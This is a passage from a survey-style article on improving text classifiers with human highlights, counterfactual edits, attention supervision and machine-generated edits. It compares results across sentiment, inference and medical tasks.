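| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

In-domain, ELECTRA gained nothing from highlights. BERT gained at least four points, although Katakkar and colleagues' introduction reports no in-domain improvement.

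Joint extraction raised out-of-domain accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points for BERT and 3.2 for ELECTRA. The exception was BERT on Yelp, where accuracy fell by about a point. Three of the sources, Amazon, Yelp and Twitter, were also used by Kaushik and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison with editing. On these three, BERT gained an average of 5.3 points from counterfactual edits, mostly on tweets, and 2.3 from joint extraction, while ELECTRA gained 4.4 from joint extraction. The two studies used different training reviews, but the gains are of the same order.

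Extract-then-classify had larger but less consistent effects. It raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp by 15.7 points and BERT's on Amazon by 14.2, but both networks did slightly worse on tweets, which are already short. These gains may not come from the highlights. A classifier that reads only extracted words differs from an ordinary one even if no human helped choose the words, and Katakkar and colleagues did not test an extractor trained without highlights.

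The labels-only networks were also at a disadvantage because Katakkar and colleagues cut every text to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which removes the end of a typical review in this collection. Longformer, which accepts whole reviews, scored 88.6 percent on Yelp and 80.3 percent on tweets without highlights in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments. Both scores are higher than either network reached with joint extraction, so access to the whole review may help as much as highlights do.

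### A quarter of the highlights

Katakkar and colleagues repeated joint extraction with highlights on only some of the 1,200 reviews. With 300 highlighted reviews, BERT's average over the five outside sources rose from 80.5 to 84.6 percent, but with all 1,200 it was only 82.7 percent. ELECTRA's average was 76.8 percent without highlights, 79.8 percent with 300 highlighted reviews and 80.1 percent with all 1,200. Zaidan and colleagues' SVM had also gotten most of its benefit from the first half of the highlights.

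Oddly, BERT did worse with more information. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the number of highlighted reviews changes the balance between the two parts of the training loss, and that choosing the settings more carefully might give equally good results with all the highlights. If so, some of BERT's gain at 25 percent comes from tuning. They also write that both networks gained about six points on Amazon and Yelp with a quarter of the highlights, but their table shows BERT's accuracy on Yelp rising only from 86.8 to 86.9.

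### A large gain for a weak SVM

The largest gain came from training the SVM with Zaidan and colleagues' contrast examples, which raised its accuracy on Yelp from 55.7 to 74.8 percent. But an SVM that Kaushik and colleagues had trained without highlights, on reviews from the same collection, scored 76.2 percent.

| Test texts | Katakkar and colleagues, labels only | Katakkar and colleagues, with highlights | Kaushik and colleagues, labels only |
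|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 75.2 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Revised IMDb reviews | 48.3 | 58.2 | 46.1 |
| Amazon | 50.9 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| Tweets | 49.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| Yelp | 55.7 | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Kaushik and colleagues gave less weight to words that occur in many reviews and tuned their settings on held-out data, while Katakkar and colleagues used plain word frequencies and fixed every setting at 1. The size of the training set can't explain the difference, since Zaidan and colleagues' ordinary SVM scored 86.9 percent in-domain with only 800 reviews, and Katakkar and colleagues' SVM fell from 80.5 percent with 900 reviews to 75.2 percent with 1,200.

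On Amazon, Yelp and tweets, highlights helped a badly tuned SVM about as much as ordinary tuning would have. But on the revised IMDb reviews, where words like "horror" point to the wrong answer, the SVM with highlights beat the other two by about ten points or more. This is the best evidence in the table that highlights made the classifier rely less on spurious features.

### Inference

For natural language inference, Katakkar and colleagues used 6,318 highlighted SNLI pairs, all labelled entailment or contradiction. Joint extraction made no significant difference to BERT's score on MNLI but lowered ELECTRA's from about 86.5 to 82. Extract-then-classify lowered ELECTRA's score more, to about 76.

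They explain the contrast with sentiment by counting how much of the vocabulary annotators ever marked, which was 21 percent of the distinct words in the film reviews and 80 percent in the inference pairs. "Amazing" suggests a positive review almost anywhere, but few words suggest entailment in general. For example, one hypothesis about dogs "drinking water" follows from a premise about a dog that drinks water on a mountainside, while another contradicts a premise about a dog leaping off a boat. Highlighting "drinking water" in the first pair doesn't help with the second.

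The explanation is plausible, but the contrast is smaller than the figures indicate. The inference pairs came from the sample that Kaushik and colleagues had built for their noise test, and that sample excluded pairs with fewer than ten highlighted words. Vocabulary also doesn't explain why gains varied across the sentiment datasets. Only 46 percent of the words highlighted in film reviews also occur in the Amazon reviews, and fewer than half of those are associated with the same label in both, yet Amazon showed some of the largest gains.

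Highlights may also lead a classifier to learn a new spurious feature. Katakkar and colleagues measured the overlap between premise and hypothesis as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both. The average was 0.25 for entailment and 0.16 for contradiction. Among highlighted words alone, the averages were 0.30 and 0.09, so the link between shared words and entailment is even stronger for a network that concentrates on highlights.

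Stacey and colleagues, however, improved inference with attention supervision. BERT gained 0.4 points on SNLI, 0.8 on a harder subset of SNLI, about 0.9 on MNLI and 1.6 on HANS, a test on which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail. It gained nothing on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult pairs. When they shuffled the attention targets, accuracy on MNLI fell about a point below that of BERT without attention supervision, so the choice of words mattered out of domain too. Highlighted words worked about as well as words taken from annotators' written explanations.

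The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Stacey and colleagues trained on about 550,000 pairs and averaged 25 runs, which let them detect a gain of less than a point. Katakkar and colleagues had five runs, and BERT's scores on MNLI typically varied by more than two points between runs, so they could easily have missed a gain that small. ELECTRA's loss of more than four points is too large to explain this way. It may come from the different training method, a possibility that Katakkar and colleagues left for future work.

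Most other attempts to use explanations for inference have failed. Stacey and colleagues recount that Hase and Bansal (2021) retrieved the explanations most relevant to each new pair and added them to the input, without success. Hase and Bansal concluded that the SNLI explanations do not meet the method's requirements, one of which is that an explanation written for one example should be relevant to others. The "drinking water" example is consistent with this conclusion.

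### Turning highlights into new texts

Unlike an edit, a highlight normally doesn't give the classifier a new text to learn from. In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) used highlights to generate new texts. They copied each film review, replaced 5 percent of the unhighlighted words with substitutes suggested by a language model, and kept the label. The label should still be right if the highlights cover the evidence for it. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of this method and of replacing words at random.

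| Training texts | IMDb | Tweets | SST | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50 reviews and 350 copies with random replacements | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50 reviews and 350 copies that keep the highlights | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |

Protecting the highlighted words added between 0.4 and 2.4 points. This small gain is unsurprising because annotators marked only about six phrases per review, none longer than three words, so random replacement would change fewer than one highlighted word per copy on average. Copies made with or without this protection also do little to remove spurious features, since a word like "horror" remains in about 95 percent of them.

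Lu and colleagues also dealt with spurious features directly. They found the phrases that the trained network relied on most and had annotators check them. If the network associated the title "Soylent Green" with positive reviews, they made copies of the reviews with the film renamed, for example to "Gang Orange". If the network had failed to use real evidence, they added the sentence containing it as a new training text.

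Lu and colleagues report that, with both steps, a network trained on 100 labelled reviews beat one trained on all 3,414 original and counterfactually edited reviews. This direct comparison with counterfactual editing favours highlighting, but part of the advantage could come from using a small training set. A network trained on 50 ordinary reviews, with no copies, scored six points higher on tweets than one trained on 1,707 ordinary reviews. A pretrained network evidently needs few film reviews to learn the task, and more of them can make it worse at judging tweets.

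### Highlights or more documents?

The largest test of highlights comes from medicine. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained networks to read pathology reports and identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages that justified a diagnosis. Metzner and colleagues added 96,679 of these to the training data as short texts with their own labels. As a control, they instead added the same number of additional labelled reports.

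They tested a version of Longformer for medical text, on its own and with an extra attention mechanism for phrases. The table shows accuracy and macro F1 in percent. Macro F1 averages the score over all 69 sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones.

| Added to 87,252 reports | Longformer, accuracy | Longformer, macro F1 | With phrase attention, accuracy | With phrase attention, macro F1 |
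|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| 96,679 highlighted passages | 88.8 | 57.1 | 90.4 | 61.7 |
| 96,679 reports | 90.3 | 61.1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |

Adding more reports worked better than adding highlights on every measure, although highlights gave the second network most of the same benefit. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more documents if accuracy is the goal. Adding highlights for only ten common cancers, at most 1,000 for each, generally reduced overall performance.

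They also trained networks on the reports with the highlighted passages removed. The first network's accuracy fell from 88.5 percent on full reports to 88.1 percent, and the second's did not fall. Training on the highlighted passages alone gave about 80 percent accuracy. A pathology report evidently contains many signs of where a cancer started, and the highlights, which cover about 4 percent of the text, mark only some of them.

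This is strong evidence against one way of using highlights. A passage of 14 words is a poor substitute for a report of almost 600, and the networks had no information about where in the report the passage belonged. Metzner and colleagues also tried training attention to match the highlights and training the networks to predict the marked words, but those versions did worse in preliminary tests. All their test reports came from the same cancer registries as the training reports, so the study didn't measure out-of-domain accuracy, where highlights have shown the most promise.

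### Other tasks and newer networks

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained an extractor and a classifier together on three tasks in *What to Learn, and How*. When trained on highlights in the usual way, the system did worse than plain BERT on inference and reading comprehension, and only half a point better on checking claims against Wikipedia.

They then penalized the extractor more for missing a highlighted word than for including an unnecessary one, and let it select whole sentences. They also gave the classifier the full text with the selected words tagged as important, instead of only those words. The best combinations of these changes raised accuracy from 68.1 to 71.2 percent on reading comprehension and from 90.2 to 91.5 percent on checking claims. The gain on inference, from 89.7 to 90.1 percent, was not significant. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is the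 best of 72 combinations (36 for inference), and all of them were measured in-domain.

In Kamp and colleagues' more recent experiments, attention supervision gave mixed results over 14 settings. It succeeded most clearly in recognising arguments, where the task is to classify whether a sentence about a topic such as the minimum wage contains an argument. Annotators have marked the words that make the argument. Classifiers for this task tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics, much as a sentiment classifier learns "horror".

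When Kamp and colleagues tested BERT on topics it had not seen in training, attention supervision raised its F1 score by a relative 14 percent, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics. This would make sense if the marked words led BERT to rely less on topic vocabulary. But ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo showed no consistent gain on either kind of topic, so the result may be specific to BERT.

Eight of the 14 settings also share one design, in which the network had to detect a type of grammatical phrase or name, and the phrase or name itself served as the rationale. Only three settings, two on hate speech and one on inference, used words that people had marked specifically to explain a label. The results are therefore better evidence about attention supervision as a technique than about the value of human reasons.

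### Better accuracy without better reasons

Ferreira and colleagues' experiments on SST suggest that attention supervision can improve accuracy without making the network use the highlighted words. Stacey and colleagues' networks seem to have changed more deeply. An ordinary inference network puts most of its attention on the hypothesis, which makes it more likely to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. After they supervised three heads in the last layer, the premise's share of attention in the layer below rose from 31 to 55 percent, although the training loss didn't directly supervise that layer. The accuracy gain was also larger on the harder subset of SNLI, which consists of pairs that a classifier gets wrong if it sees only the hypothesis. Attention alone can't prove that the network used the premise more, but the larger gain on these pairs also suggests that it did.

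Research on medical images gives another reason not to judge such training by the model's explanations. Viviano and colleagues, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to ignore everything outside the regions experts had outlined. This could improve accuracy on images from a different distribution, but networks whose saliency matched the outlines better did not reliably generalise better. A developer who trains a classifier on highlights therefore still has to test it on texts from another source, even if its saliency falls on the right words.

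### Sufficiency

Since highlights help in some cases and not in others, it would be useful to know in advance which ones are worth training on. The usual measure is sufficiency, which compares a trained network's confidence in a label when it reads the whole text with its confidence when it reads only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = *p*(label | full text) − *p*(label | highlighted words)

A score of zero means the highlighted words alone give the same confidence as the full text. A positive score means the rest of the text made the network more confident, and a negative score means it made the network less confident. One would expect highlights with low scores to be informative, and therefore the most useful in training.

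The invented numbers below show why this need not be so. The label is "negative", and it is correct.

| *p* from full text | *p* from highlights | Sufficiency | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | The network already understands the highlighted words |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | The network has not learned what the highlighted words mean |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 | Other words mislead the network |
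| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | The network is relying on other words, perhaps "horror" |

Sufficiency measures how well a network trained without highlights can already use them, not how much it could learn from them. The first two rows have the same score, but the network has nothing to learn from the highlights in one and much to learn in the other. The last row has the worst score, yet it may describe the case that highlighting should correct.

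Kamp and colleagues found no reliable link between a dataset's average sufficiency and the benefit of attention supervision. For individual texts, they found roughly the reverse of what they had expected. In the task where supervision helped BERT most, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The formula partly explains this gap, because a text can score high only if the network assigns the correct label a high probability when given the full text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the surrounding words more than the quality of the highlights.

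A text cut down to its highlights is also unlike anything the network has seen in training. Carton and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on natural language inference fell from 89.7 to 73.9 percent when it read only the highlighted words. When they also trained it on such fragments, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent. That figure is misleading too, because annotators had followed different instructions for each label, so the pattern of highlighting probably revealed the label. The same highlights can therefore look poor or nearly perfect, depending on whether the network was trained on fragments.

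Some highlights are insufficient. In Carton and colleagues' data, one claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator did not highlight the best evidence against it, which is that the company belongs to the Wanda Group. Carton and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by training only on highlights from which BERT could predict the right label. Accuracy was 0.2 to 1.3 points lower than when they used all the highlights, perhaps because the filter left fewer training examples.

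Metzner and colleagues filtered their highlights as well. Removing the least sufficient ones raised the first network's macro F1 from 57.1 to 58.6 percent, but a stricter filter was less effective, and it made the second network slightly worse than no filter. Their version of the measure uses the network's predicted label, even when it is wrong. If the network misclassifies a report and the highlighted passage supports the right diagnosis, the passage gets a poor score and the filter may discard it, even though it could have corrected the mistake.

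### When highlighting has helped

Highlighting has helped most when the same kinds of words count as evidence across texts and the test texts come from a different source. Both conditions held for classifiers trained on film reviews and tested on Amazon reviews, and for those tested on arguments about new topics. In natural language inference, where the evidence depends on how two sentences relate, the gains have been smaller, at most 1.6 points in Stacey and colleagues' experiments.

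Weaker classifiers have gained more from highlighting. The badly tuned SVM improved by 19 points on Yelp, while BERT usually improved by a few points or less. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, attention supervision added 0.4 points to BERT's accuracy on SNLI but only 0.1 to that of DeBERTa, a stronger network. This is a reason to expect only small gains with current language models, although none of these experiments used one.

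It also helps if annotators mark generously. Carton and colleagues gave BERT only the highlighted words in the reading comprehension task, then removed some of them or added irrelevant ones. BERT did better than with the full text until about 40 percent of the highlighted words were missing, and adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On the other two tasks, the highlights helped only if they kept more than 90 percent of their words. Similarly, Kamp and colleagues found that, for hate speech highlighted by several people, attention supervision mostly worked better when they used words that any annotator had marked than when they used only words that all the annotators had marked.

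The training method also matters. The classifier usually needs to keep the full text, as Zaidan and colleagues found with their SVM and Carton and colleagues with BERT. Extract-then-classify was an exception on Amazon and Yelp reviews, where it did very well, but it did badly on inference and slightly reduced accuracy on tweets.

Highlights make most sense when labelled documents are scarce, but a few may not be enough. Metzner and colleagues' small batches of highlights did more harm than good, whereas 300 highlighted film reviews were enough for Katakkar and colleagues. A developer who can get more labelled texts should compare highlights with the extra texts, because in the pathology study extra reports alone did better than highlights.

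## Letting models supply the edits and the highlights

People have to read a text before they can edit or highlight it, so both take more work as the training set grows. A trained network can mark words in any number of texts. Researchers have used these marks in place of human highlights and to guide where a program edits. They have also had language models write the edits.

### Teaching one network with another's attributions

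In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured how much a student network learns from a teacher network's attributions. The teacher was a BERT classifier that labelled 93.5 percent of IMDb reviews correctly. For each training review, the student received the teacher's predicted label and the 10 percent of the review's words that an attribution method scored highest. It learned from these words either through a penalty on its attention or by predicting them as a second task. The student then predicted the teacher's labels for new reviews with no words marked. The table shows the percentage of these new reviews on which a BERT student agreed with the teacher.

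| Marked words | Attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | Attention penalty, 2,000 reviews | Second task, 4,000 reviews | Second task, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Largest gradients | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Largest gradient times embedding | 91.7 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Highest attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

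The attention-selected words raised agreement by about two points, while both kinds of saliency-selected words did little better than random ones. The choice of method mattered because the methods selected different words. Only 30 percent of the attention-selected words were also among those with the largest gradients, compared with 10 percent of random words.

The largest gain was for a BiLSTM student without an attention layer. With 4,000 reviews, its agreement rose from 71.1 to 78.1 percent. Marking random words instead raised it to 75.8 percent, and marking the opening words of positive reviews and the words just after the opening in negative ones raised it to 77.4 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from having a second task, whichever words it used.

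These students learned to copy the teacher, not to label reviews correctly. A perfect copy would always agree with the teacher but label only 93.5 percent of reviews correctly. If the teacher counts "horror" against a film, directing the student's attention to that word helps it make the same mistake and raises its agreement score. The experiment therefore shows that attention can pass on a network's behaviour, including its faults. When Pruthi and colleagues used human labels and rationales instead, accuracy improved. With 600 of Zaidan and colleagues' reviews, BERT's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 81.5 percent.

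*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies a similar test to language models that answer questions. It uses a template to turn feature attributions into sentences. Reading these sentences directly could help another model predict the answers, but the gains did not carry over to student models trained on the sentences.

### Why a network's attributions can repeat its errors

*Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (2023) points out that attributions need little or no extra annotation, which makes them attractive as attention targets. But they need less annotation because they leave out the person who would know that "horror" is a genre, so they can only reflect what the network learned from its labels.

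In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) tried to correct the targets automatically. They trained a small recurrent network with attention, then set the attention on one marked word at a time to zero. If this changed the predicted probabilities by less than 0.3, they halved the word's importance in the target. After checking every text, they retrained the network on the corrected targets and repeated the process for up to five rounds.

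The initial targets came either from the network's own attention or from public resources. The public resource was SentiWordNet, a list of opinion words, for film reviews, and a program that recognises names for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Attention targets | SST | IMDb | Hockey or baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Network's own attention | 83.5 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
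| Network's own attention, corrected | 84.4 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Public resource | 85.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Public resource, corrected | 85.7 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

Training a network to match its own earlier attention lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The correction restored the lost accuracy, but on film reviews the network did only about as well as it had without any targets. The list of opinion words, which adds knowledge from outside the training data, helped more. All these scores are in-domain, so they cannot show whether the network relied less on spurious features.

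There is reason to doubt that it did. In the earlier three-word review, "boring horror film", removing "horror" changed the output by 0.13 and removing "boring" changed it by 0.11. With a cut-off of 0.12, the correction would keep "horror" and downgrade "boring". Checking the prediction makes the targets more faithful to the network, but a network that has learned a spurious feature does rely on that feature for its predictions. A word list might not help either, since "horror" is probably a negative word in most lists.

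### Using saliency to choose where to edit

A program that writes counterfactual edits has to decide which words to change and what to put in their place. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, automated both decisions. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary labelled texts. In each text that it labels correctly, select the words with the largest gradients.
2. Blank out the selected words and train T5, a model that can fill gaps in a text, to restore them when given the label.
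3. Give T5 a different label and have it fill the gaps again.
4. Keep the new text only if the classifier from the first step gives it the intended label.

In one original pair, the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" entails the hypothesis "The men riding together". The method produced one contradiction by changing the hypothesis to "The men riding horses" and another by changing the premise to "A group of men sitting in a crowded cafe".

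In the second step, T5 can often guess the missing words from their context, so it may learn to ignore the label. Wen and colleagues therefore added a penalty for restoring the original words when the label is wrong. For each missing word *z*, the loss is:

−log *p*(*z* | context, true label) − *α* log(1 − *p*(*z* | context, wrong label))

On the inference task, the penalty raised the share of edits that flipped the label from 42 to 69 percent. It was much less effective when the researchers trained T5 on random gaps instead of saliency-selected ones, because most words in a text are compatible with any label.

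The first and last steps both depend on a classifier that may have learned spurious features. If it relies on genre, it may select "horror" in a negative review, T5 may replace the word with "romance", and the classifier may accept the result as positive. The training set would contain "horror" in a negative text and "romance" in a positive one, which strengthens the association that editing should remove. Using only texts that the classifier labels correctly doesn't prevent this, because it can reach the correct label through spurious features.

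Wen and colleagues compared the selected words with human rationales on inference pairs and found an F1 score of 0.46. They also ran a version of the noise test, which Kaushik and colleagues had not done for saliency on this task. Masking the saliency-selected words lowered BERT's accuracy faster than masking the others, both in and out of domain. The selection was imperfect, but it found words that matter beyond the training source.

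In their main comparison, Wen and colleagues added either AutoCAD's edits or the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues' 2019 dataset to 20,000 SNLI pairs. Averaged over out-of-domain and deliberately difficult test sets, the smaller version of BERT scored 60.4 percent without edits, 65.4 percent with human edits and 68.4 percent with AutoCAD's. The larger version of RoBERTa scored 75.1, 78.1 and 78.3 percent, in the same order. However, AutoCAD could edit any of the 20,000 pairs, while people had edited only about 1,700 of them. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare the edits with extra unedited pairs, which Huang and colleagues had found to be as useful as human edits.

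The sentiment results suggest that much of the benefit of AutoCAD's edits appears only on edited test texts. On Yelp, the larger RoBERTa scored 95.6 percent with those edits, 95.5 percent with copies of the training sentences translated into another language and back, and 96.2 percent with copies in which BERT had replaced random words. Neither kind of copy is meant to change the label. On human-edited reviews, AutoCAD was ahead with 94.5 percent, compared with 92.6 for translation and 88.3 for random replacement.

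### Cleaning up a poor selection

If training on machine-made edits produces a classifier that chooses better words, that classifier can make better edits for the next round. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) applies this idea to reviews that cover several aspects of a product, such as a beer's smell and taste. The task is to predict the rating for one aspect, but the ratings are correlated because people who like a beer's smell usually like its taste.

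Their network has a selector that picks one sentence and a classifier that sees only that sentence. Training favours selections that help the classifier predict the rating. To make an edit, the method replaces the selected sentence with one the selector picked from a review with the opposite rating. It then trains a new selector on the original and edited reviews, and repeats the process until the selections stabilise.

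Suppose the review "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic" is labelled positive for smell. If the selector correctly picks the first sentence, the edit might be "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic", labelled negative. The praise for the taste now occurs with both labels. If the selector wrongly picks the second sentence, the edit might be "This beer smells great. It smells terrible". This review contradicts itself, but it does less harm than "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible", because it doesn't teach the network that a bad taste means a bad smell.

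Plyler and Chi analyse a simplified version in which each aspect is either good or bad. Suppose the selector is wrong for a share *α* of the reviews, and the sentences it inserts are about the wrong aspect equally often. Let *p* be the probability that the smell sentence agrees with the label in the original data, and *q* the same probability for the taste sentence. After editing, the probabilities become:

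- Smell: (1 − *α*)*p* + *α*/2
- Taste: *αq* + (1 − *α*)/2

The table uses the values from one of their examples, *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.85.

| Data | Smell agrees with label | Taste agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Edited, selector wrong 27% of the time | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Edited, selector wrong 5% of the time | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Edited, selector always right | 0.90 | 0.50 |
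| Edited, selector wrong 60% of the time | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Even a selector that is wrong 27 percent of the time widens the gap between smell and taste from 0.05 to 0.20. This makes the next selector's choice easier, so it makes fewer mistakes and widens the gap further. But if the first selector is wrong more than about 53 percent of the time, taste becomes a better predictor of the label than smell, and further rounds can remove the information about smell instead.

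In experiments on beer and hotel reviews, Plyler and Chi measured precision, the share of selected sentences that annotators had also marked as about the right aspect. They ran the method three times for each aspect.

| Aspect | No edits | One round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Beer: smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 |
| Beer: feel in the mouth | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 |
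| Hotel: location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| Hotel: service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 |

Repetition worked very well for smell and location but made almost no difference for cleanliness. Results for cleanliness and mouthfeel also varied widely between runs, which fits the prediction that the outcome depends on the starting point. The paper reports how well the selections match human annotation but not whether the classifiers became more accurate on texts from other sources.

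The method also assumes that the right words predict the label better than any others. If "horror" predicted negative reviews better than opinion words did, repetition would make the selector choose it more consistently. On restaurant reviews written by a language model, where the researchers had not specified an aspect, the selector settled on food in two of the three runs and on something else in the third.

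*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) limits the damage from a bad edit in another way. It generates a set of counterfactuals for each text and bases the training signal on the classifier's predictions for the whole set.

### Rewriting by style transfer

Other methods rewrite a text without first marking words for a second program to change. Style transfer is meant to change one property of a text, such as its sentiment, while preserving the rest. In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues used four style-transfer methods from 2017 to 2020 to turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. They then trained classifiers on the original and rewritten reviews together. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, with the best of the four methods for each source.

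| Training data | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only, same total number | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Originals and best style transfer | 78.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

Human edits beat every style-transfer method for all four kinds of classifier on all three sources. Kaushik and colleagues write that the automatic rewrites "often" gave better out-of-domain results than the same amount of original data, but their table shows this in only eight of 48 comparisons. They are more accurate in their conclusion, where they write "in some cases". None of the four methods helped the SVM as much as extra reviews did.

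Simple word replacement has similar problems. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a method that replaces influential words with their antonyms. In one review, a critic calls it "amazing" that the film-makers "had the guts" to call their film *Wuthering Heights*. The method changed "amazing" to "unimpressive", but the sentence was still negative. The paper also reports that classifiers improved as people supervised more of the generation.

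Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let the program change more of the text. They extracted a review's main concepts, such as "film" and "source material", and had a version of GPT-2 trained on reviews of the opposite sentiment write a new sentence containing them. Topic words therefore appear with both labels, as they do in human edits, but the rest of the sentence can change completely. Out of domain, these rewrites were more useful than minimal edits from two automatic methods, and on most tests they also beat the human edits from the 2019 dataset. Automatic edits evidently don't have to be minimal to be useful, and minimal edits may have too little variety, as Huang and colleagues suspected.

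### Using a tenth of the human labels

A program can produce many edits with little effort, but someone still has to label each one correctly. Adding "supposed to be" to praise reverses the label, as in the edited Atlantis review, but many other small changes do not. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated most of this labelling.

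The researchers used Polyjuice, a generator based on GPT-2, to edit sentences from film reviews. People labelled 100 of the edits, and the researchers used these to train a second classifier. It takes the original sentence, its label and the edit as input, so it can learn that adding "supposed to be" tends to reverse a positive label. This classifier labelled another 900 edits. The researchers also focused the generator on edits whose labels were uncertain, since these should be the most informative. The table shows error rates in percent.

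| Training data | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Edits labelled by the original classifier | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Edits labelled by the pairwise classifier | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| The same, concentrating on uncertain edits | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Texts from the test source | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

Letting the original classifier label the edits was useless, as one would expect if its labels only repeat what it has already learned. A hundred human labels were enough to make the edits useful. On other machine-made edits, the method also did about as well as having people label all 1,000.

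The "10 percent" figure overstates the saving, because Polyjuice was itself trained on earlier collections of originals paired with counterfactual edits. The study also does not compare the 1,000 edits with 1,000 new ordinary sentences. Some of the data looks odd. In one example, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labeled positive and its negation negative, though neither sentence gives an opinion of a film.

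### Language models as editors

An instruction-following language model can write an edit from the same request as a person. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those of ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice for training detectors of sexism and hate speech. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits per method and task and found that ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14 percent of the sexism edits and 42 percent of the hate speech edits. The other two models failed more often. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still sexist.

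ChatGPT also changed more of the text than people did. Its edits differed from the originals by an average of 11.6 tokens for sexism and 14.5 for hate speech, compared with 2.4 and 6.7 for human edits. For example, it turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers".

RoBERTa detectors trained on ChatGPT's edits did better on outside datasets than those trained on the other models' edits, and came close to those trained on human edits. Human edits worked best for detecting hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because people had checked the human edits, while the researchers assumed that every machine edit had the opposite label. Its edits came close despite having so many wrong labels, which suggests that checking them would have made them more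 useful.

These results are for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested three more recent open models, all still well behind the strongest models of late 2026. In its method, a language model edits a text and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the label has not changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, a list of the words with the highest attributions, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit. The table shows the percentage of edits that changed BERT's label, both for a single request and for repeated attempts guided by written criticism.

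| Model | Film reviews: single | Film reviews: repeated | SNLI hypotheses: single | SNLI hypotheses: repeated | SNLI premises: single | SNLI premises: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5 | 98.4 | 40.4 | 77.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4 | 98.0 | 52.4 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.4 | 99.6 | 53.4 | 68.0 | 40.2 | 56.6 |

Repeated attempts worked almost every time on film reviews. Llama's repeated edits were slightly more similar to the originals (0.895, where 1 means identical) than its single attempts (0.868), so the repeated attempts did not require drastic rewriting. On the inference task, Llama's edits became less similar to the originals with repetition. Attributions were useful feedback, but for all three models, written criticism led to more label changes on the inference task than feedback from SHAP, a widely used attribution method.

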